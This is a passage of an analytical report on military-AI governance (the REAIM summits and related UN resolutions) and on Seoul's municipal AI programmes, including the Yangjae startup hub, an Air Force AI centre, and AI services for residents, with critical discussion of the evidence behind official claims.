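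Later events support the explanation about the forum. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so China cannot have objected to the basic idea for long. It may still have disliked the broader wording about "informing" such decisions. When the UN General Assembly voted on military AI in 2025, China was not among the ten states that opposed the resolution or abstained.

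### The criticism, and the work at the UN

RSIS argued in January 2025 that the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. The text contained no guidance on implementation and had no institutional backing. Harjani proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more money for the Global Commission. Brekelmans had raised a related problem in Seoul, asking how states should deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying".

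Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) defended the slow pace, calling the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warning that many countries would not take part if the process went "too fast, too soon". The regional consultations gave smaller countries a hearing, with 15 countries taking part in Singapore and 14 in Chile. But total endorsements rose only from 57 to 61, and in Southeast Asia only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had signed up by January 2025.

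The UN's later work on military AI is a stronger argument for the Blueprint's value. In November 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/239 before the end of the year. It asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of states, companies and others, which he published in June 2025. The resolution was not entirely a result of the Blueprint, because Kenya's defence minister was already announcing it at the Seoul summit. But South Korean officials had said they would use the Blueprint as the basis for discussion in New York, and RSIS found key ideas from REAIM in the resolution.

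On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a second resolution from the same two sponsors, 80/58, by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States, which had endorsed both REAIM texts under Biden, voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Assembly also adopted resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, including those that had accepted the nuclear sentence in Seoul. Those states were evidently more comfortable with the principle in a REAIM document than in a General Assembly demand.

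Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such talks under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted another resolution, which provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States are due to discuss there what they want these efforts to produce. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) pointed out that they have not settled this question at the UN or in REAIM.

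The older UN talks on autonomous weapons have also made little progress. In November 2026 they ended with a weakened agreement to keep talking, after opposition from the United States and Russia, and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### From A Coruña to Nairobi

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the outcome document at the summit. The number reached 40 by late February, and the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now has 45 countries. Neither the United States nor China is on it. Most of the 45 are European, with four from Africa and three from Latin America, which weakens the claim that REAIM has broadened support for common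 principles.

The REAIM Pathways to Action is more practical than the Blueprint. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting, training before personnel use a system in operations, and a senior official in charge of responsible AI. It also includes possible crisis-communication arrangements between states.

| Text | Endorsers | US | China | Human role | Nuclear weapons | Legal reviews of weapons |
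|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Human oversight of AI systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | "Appropriate" involvement, including control over the use of force | Human control and involvement | States should develop procedures |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | No | No | AI should support human judgement and not replace it | Not mentioned | States should conduct reviews |

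The new text builds on the Blueprint in general terms but omits the nuclear sentence. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why states ignored the Global Commission's call for a binding agreement on the subject, but it does little to explain why they dropped a non-binding sentence that the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan had accepted 17 months earlier.

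Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, gives two reasons for the lower support. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. If Afina is right, REAIM loses signatories when it adds the detail that critics had found missing in Seoul.

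The A Coruña summit ended with no host named for the next one, and RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth. On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, promised a focus on "practical implementation", according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa's first*. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, still considers REAIM useful for working out technical questions that do not suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI. Harjani advises Kenya against making another outcome document the main goal and again suggests working groups, much as in the commentary published four months after the Seoul summit.

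## What the city of Seoul has built: the Yangjae hub, the AI foundation and services for residents

While South Korea's national ministries ran the two summits, the Seoul Metropolitan Government was expanding its own AI programmes. It supports startups in the Yangjae area of southern Seoul, has turned its digital agency into an AI agency, and uses AI in transport, flood warnings and welfare. Nearly all the figures on these programmes come from the city or its districts, which announce plans more often than results.

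### The startup hub in Yangjae

The city has run the Seoul AI Hub, formerly the AI Yangjae Hub, since 2017. It was the country's first centre specialising in AI startups, according to a city release carried by Smart City Korea (2024). A new building was due to open in May 2024, the month of the AI Seoul Summit. Asia Economy's *Seoul City to Open 'Seoul AI Hub' in May for AI Development* reported that the building's tenants would include the AI graduate school of KAIST, a leading science university.

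Resident companies get office space, consulting, introductions to investors and help with expanding abroad. Companies based elsewhere have been able to join as members since 2021. The hub also helps pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models. Its call for applicants, *2025년 AI 기업 고성능 컴퓨팅 인프라 지원사업 참여기업 모집공고* (Seoul AI Hub, 2025), offered five companies about 60 million won (roughly $45,000) each in cloud computing to develop models. Another 20 early-stage companies could get 10 million won each. Companies in the first group had to contribute 20% of the sum, and those in the second 10%. The city later added money and says 86 startups received GPU support that year.

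English versions of the city's accounts often misstate sums of money. Korean counts large sums in *eok*, units of 100 million, and translation software tends to turn each *eok* into a billion, which is ten times too much. For example, the English text of the city's review of 2025, on Smart City Korea (2026), gives the cost of AI trials at 20 companies as 10 billion won. The hub's Korean call for that scheme, *2025년 AI 전환(AX) 지원 사업 참여 컨소시엄 모집 공고* (Seoul AI Hub, 2025), offered about 20 consortia up to 50 million won each, or at most about 1 billion won in total.

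The same error almost certainly affects the hub's best-known results. The English text on Smart City Korea lists total sales of 3,560 billion won and total investment of 3,670 billion won for the companies the hub had supported by early 2024. Three years earlier, the totals were 126.1 billion and 88.3 billion. Dividing the 2024 figures by ten gives a believable rate of growth.

The earlier figures in the table come from a city newsletter, *“AI Yangjae Hub” To Become Global Hub for AI Research and Start-ups* (Seoul Metropolitan Government, 2020), and from city announcements reported in *Seoul City 'AI Yangjae Hub' Achieved Record High Sales* (Lim) and *Seoul City 'AI Yangjae Hub' Resident Companies Secure 37.5 Billion Won Investment* (Lim).

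| Period | Companies | Sales, billion won | Investment, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | About 80 residents | 60.7 | 36.2 |
| 2020 | About 80 residents | 65.3 | 52.1 |
| April to June 2021 | About 80 residents | 15.2 | 37.5 |
| Total to early 2024 | More than 360 supported | 356 (corrected) | 367 (corrected) |

These figures are the companies' own sales and fundraising, and how much the hub contributed is unclear without a comparison with similar startups elsewhere. A few companies also account for much of the money. In the second quarter of 2021, two companies, one in vehicle entertainment systems and one in document digitisation, each raised more than 10 billion won, and together they raised over half the total.

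The hub had 94 companies in July 2022, according to Daum News' *Seoul AI Hub serves as networking home for startups*. Asia Economy (2026) reported that it "houses over 430 startups", but that number probably includes companies that have left. Crowdworks, which prepares training data for AI, is one company that left, and it has since gone public. Its chief executive told Daum that the hub had given the company great support.

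Yangjae and neighbouring Umyeon-dong became South Korea's first special zone for AI in November 2024. Companies there get priority when they apply for patents, and immigration rules allow residence periods of five years instead of three, according to Asia Economy's *Seocho District Selects 30 AI Startups for 'Quarter-Price Office Space'*. Seocho, the district that includes Yangjae, has its own elected mayor and its own budget for the zone. The area already had about 500 AI and IT companies when the district set a target of 1,000 startups, according to Asia Economy's *Seocho-gu "To Attract 1,000 Startups to Yangjae AI Special Zone*. The district has since opened a centre with cheap offices and set up a first investment fund of 87 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Seocho District Opens ‘Seocho AICT Excellent Enterprise Center’ in Yangjae AI Zone*.

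In November 2025 the city opened an Industrial AX (AI transformation) Innovation Center at the hub for ordinary businesses that want to use AI but lack the staff or equipment. According to Asia Economy's *Seoul Accelerates Industrial AI Transformation... Launches 'AX Innovation Center'*, advisers examine a company's processes and data, draw up a plan, match the company with an AI supplier and run a trial. The city's main example is an online children's clothing shop whose sales rose 64% after it started using automatic recommendations. The city chose this example itself and gives no average for the 20 companies in the scheme.

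#### Research partners and the Air Force

The hub's main foreign partner is Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. Startups work with a Mila researcher on a technical problem. Mila (2025) confirms that seven startups joined that year, and The Korea Times' *Seoul inks AI partnership with Imperial College London to boost European research* puts the total since 2023 at 20. Their projects include building a 3D model of a face from one photograph, finding faults in circuit boards and predicting disease from pets' health records.

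The European links are newer. The city announced one with Cyber Valley, a German research consortium, in February 2024, and signed an agreement with Imperial College London in August 2026. Under the Imperial agreement, the hub was to choose two startups in October for ten weeks of joint research in London.

The hub also houses a military AI centre, which the South Korean Air Force opened on 28 October 2026 as an enlarged version of one the city had hosted since 2024. The city provided research space, a server room and a secure data room, where startups and researchers from Seoul National University can work with sensitive military data. According to 서울Pn's *서울시가 판 펼친 ‘공군AX거점’서 K방산 경쟁력 높인다* (2026), the startups are developing models that draft battle plans, identify targets automatically and track moving ones. Kim Deuk-hwa, president of the company developing the battle-plan model, said that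 it would help commanders and that the aim was to cut decision time to a few seconds. The centre plans to have the model in service by 2030.

Governments at the REAIM summit in Seoul had listed decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. The speed that the developers want makes the "appropriate" human involvement set out in the Blueprint for Action harder to achieve, because a commander with a few seconds can approve a plan but has little time to examine it. At the opening, the Air Force's chief of staff spoke of concentrating on "AI that fights", and the city's economic chief spoke of business opportunities and a more competitive defence industry. The city plans to help the centre find five new projects a year until 2030.

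The largest project in Yangjae, Seoul AI Tech City, is still a plan. It would cover 270,000 square metres, ten times the size of the hub, and include universities, foreign research institutes, housing and cultural venues. Construction is due to start in 2028. The city also wants to link Yangjae with a robotics cluster in nearby Suseo, where it plans to complete a robot technology centre by 2030.

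### From digital foundation to AI foundation

The city founded the Seoul Digital Foundation in June 2016 to work on smart-city projects, digital skills and the use of data in administration. The agency is now called the Seoul AI Foundation, and its interests have changed with the technology of the day. According to its brochure, it held a drone festival in 2018, opened a virtual "metaverse" office in 2021 and ran an AI prompt-writing contest in April 2024.

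The new name was part of a wider plan that Mayor Oh Se-hoon announced in February 2025 at the city's AI SEOUL 2025 conference. The plan has seven strategies, covering talent, infrastructure, investment, the use of AI in other industries, international cooperation, public engagement and administration. Wowtale's *Seoul Launches Seven Key Strategies to Lead AI-Driven Industrial Transformation* (2025) lists the targets, and readers can check some of them against the city's review of 2025 on Smart City Korea.

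| Target of February 2025 | What the city has reported since |
|---|---|
| Train 10,000 AI specialists a year | In 2025, 6,900 participants in campus courses and 2,700 people trained through a university programme; 3,300 places at job academies |
| Create a 500 billion won AI investment fund in 2025 and 2026 | 262.5 billion won by January 2026 (corrected), of which the city paid 15 billion |
| Give startups more computing power | GPU support for 86 startups in 2025 |
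| Start building Seoul AI Tech City in 2028 | Planning continues |
| Turn the Seoul Digital Foundation into the Seoul AI Foundation | Done in May 2025 |

The training figures add up to more than 10,000, but they include participants and places as well as people who finished a course, and someone who attends a short campus programme is not necessarily a specialist. The English text again gives sums ten times higher for the fund. The lower figure for the city's share fits better with Financial News' *Seoul City Makes First Investment in 'AI Transformation'* (2025), which reported an initial city payment of 30 billion won into the larger fund that contains the AI fund. The AI fund was just over half its target size at the start of the year in which it was due to be completed. In October 2026 the city still described 500 billion won as an aim, and by then it had announced a 4 trillion won fund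 to start in 2027.

The renamed foundation held its launch ceremony on 21 May 2025. Asia Economy's *Seoul Digital Foundation Rebrands as 'Seoul AI Foundation'* reported that it would be the "control tower" for the city's AI policy and run programmes on urban problems, robotics and other physical AI, public services, ethics and industry. It planned to pursue ethical AI through education and campaigns, which do not give it the power to stop a city department from using a bad system.

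The foundation developed an "AI work manual" for the city government in June 2024. Staff can learn from a manual how to use AI well, but it protects residents only if it limits practices such as entering residents' personal data into a commercial chatbot, and if someone checks that staff follow those limits.

#### A directory and a test

On 15 April 2026 the foundation opened the Seoul AI Platform, a website where anyone can look for AI experts and companies and propose joint projects. It started with more than 1,000 experts and 500 companies, according to Asia Economy's *Looking for AI Collaboration Partners or Experts?*. The foundation checks experts' degrees and work experience before listing them. One intended use is public procurement. For example, an institution that wants to analyse residents' complaints with AI can request a professor of generative AI, and the site suggests people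 for the panel that will judge the bids. The site could help small public bodies that know no specialists, but the number of registered experts does not show how many projects it has led to.

The foundation also recently produced a model for assessing how well public bodies adopt and use AI. It has four domains (governance, infrastructure, service and alignment), divided into ten subcategories and 32 indicators. Staff compared 17 AI indexes from South Korea and abroad, drafted a version for the country's public sector and revised it with comments from local experts. IfM Engage, part of the University of Cambridge, then reviewed the structure and indicators.

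The headline of Asia Economy's *Seoul AI Foundation and University of Cambridge* presents the model as joint work, but the article describes Cambridge's role as validation. The reviewers judged the model's design, which does not establish that the scores public bodies later receive will be reliable. The foundation planned to try the model on local governments and public institutions.

This kind of assessment could matter because the national government has started to count the use of AI when it evaluates public institutions. That gives managers a reason to adopt AI whether or not it improves a service. The model might correct for this, since it covers accountability and services to citizens as well as infrastructure. But the foundation is also responsible for spreading AI through the city's administration, so the assessments would be more convincing if an outside body carried them out and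 published the results.

### Services for residents

According to *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption* (Jhoo, 2026), a municipal AI committee oversees 61 initiatives in the city's administration. They include software that forecasts flooding on 15 high-risk main roads during heavy rain, automated check-ins on vulnerable or isolated households, and self-driving buses for people who work late or early shifts. The article, based on a city announcement, gives no costs or measured results for these services.

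Seocho district has described some of its own systems in more detail. At one new pedestrian crossing, radar and vehicle detectors pick up approaching cars and pedestrians from 50 metres before the junction. The equipment wirelessly alerts electronic signs, which warn of the approach and give drivers turning right time to stop. The district expects right-turn accidents to fall drastically. A simple test would be to compare accidents at the crossing before and after the installation, and at similar crossings without it.

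The district's welfare service automatically phones people who live alone to ask how they are, and offers them counselling or other support. It can reach many more people than social workers could call themselves. Its value depends on what happens when someone does not answer or says something is wrong, and on how soon a person follows up.

Seocho also uses software that searches camera footage for missing people and problem vehicles and flags behaviour such as intrusion, falls and "wandering". Wandering is harder to define than a fall. It may be a sign of dementia, but it may also mean that a person has nowhere to go, in which case the software has flagged someone who needs no help from the police. Street cameras also raise harder privacy questions than phone calls, because residents can refuse a call but cannot easily opt out of being filmed. The district presents the system as a public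 safety measure. Whether that justification is enough depends partly on how often the system raises false alarms, how long the district keeps the footage and who may search it.

#### Self-driving buses

In January 2026 Seoul had one early-morning self-driving bus route, the A160 between Dobong and Yeongdeungpo. Asia Economy reported that the city then planned to expand the service to four routes and run 18 self-driving buses in total, including shuttles and neighbourhood buses. The city also planned to introduce a driverless taxi in October 2026. In September it set a target of 500 self-driving buses by 2030 (Jung, 2026, *Seoul launches $65 bil. plan targeting global top 3 city status*).

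The dawn buses help cleaners and other early workers, who have few alternatives at that hour, but they do little about traffic congestion, which is mainly a rush-hour problem. When the city surveyed 8,531 people in February 2025 for its smart-city plan, 37.5% named congestion as the problem most in need of attention, ahead of safety at 21.2% and the environment at 16.2%, according to The Korea Times' *Traffic, crime, fine dust top Seoul residents' smart city concerns* (2026). The survey was about priorities, so it does not show that residents approve of any particular AI system.

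The next large scheme for residents is the Youth AI Ladder. It would give young people vouchers for generative AI tools, along with workspace and training. In October 2026 the city was still finalising it, and Oh promised it priority in the next budget.

### How Seoul ranks among AI cities

The city announced in October 2026 that it had ranked third in the first AI Cities Index from The Observer, a British newspaper, behind San Francisco and New York. The index compares 57 cities in 36 countries on 50 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. Seoul came first in implementation, ahead of Tokyo in third place and Singapore in fifth. The Observer contrasted Seoul's coordinated approach with the scattered pilot projects of American cities.

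Jhoo uses "implementation" to mean the institutions, infrastructure and skilled people a city needs to use AI in business, education and government. A city can therefore score well for having a committee, a hub and a training programme before anyone knows whether its services work. Oh seemed to accept that there was more to do when he promised to turn the city's competitiveness into business growth and "a higher quality of life".

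Other indexes produce different results. In *AI Cities Index 2026*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that Counterpoint Research ranked Seoul second of 100 cities, one point behind Singapore. Counterpoint looks at government initiatives, investment, infrastructure and research, so its index also mostly measures what goes into a city's AI programmes.

*BCG's Intelligent Cities Index 2026* (Awad, Mourtada and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm BCG, bases a quarter of each city's score on outcomes for residents, such as quality of life and economic opportunity, and another quarter on how much people use the technology and how satisfied they are with it. Seoul came tenth of 61 cities. It was in the top ten for strategy and for governance, but not for adoption or outcomes. The index covers digital technology in general, and the outcomes have many causes besides AI, so this does not show that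 Seoul's AI services have failed. Awad and colleagues also found that a government's readiness for AI does not by itself determine results, and that some well-prepared cities were slow to turn their preparation into working services.
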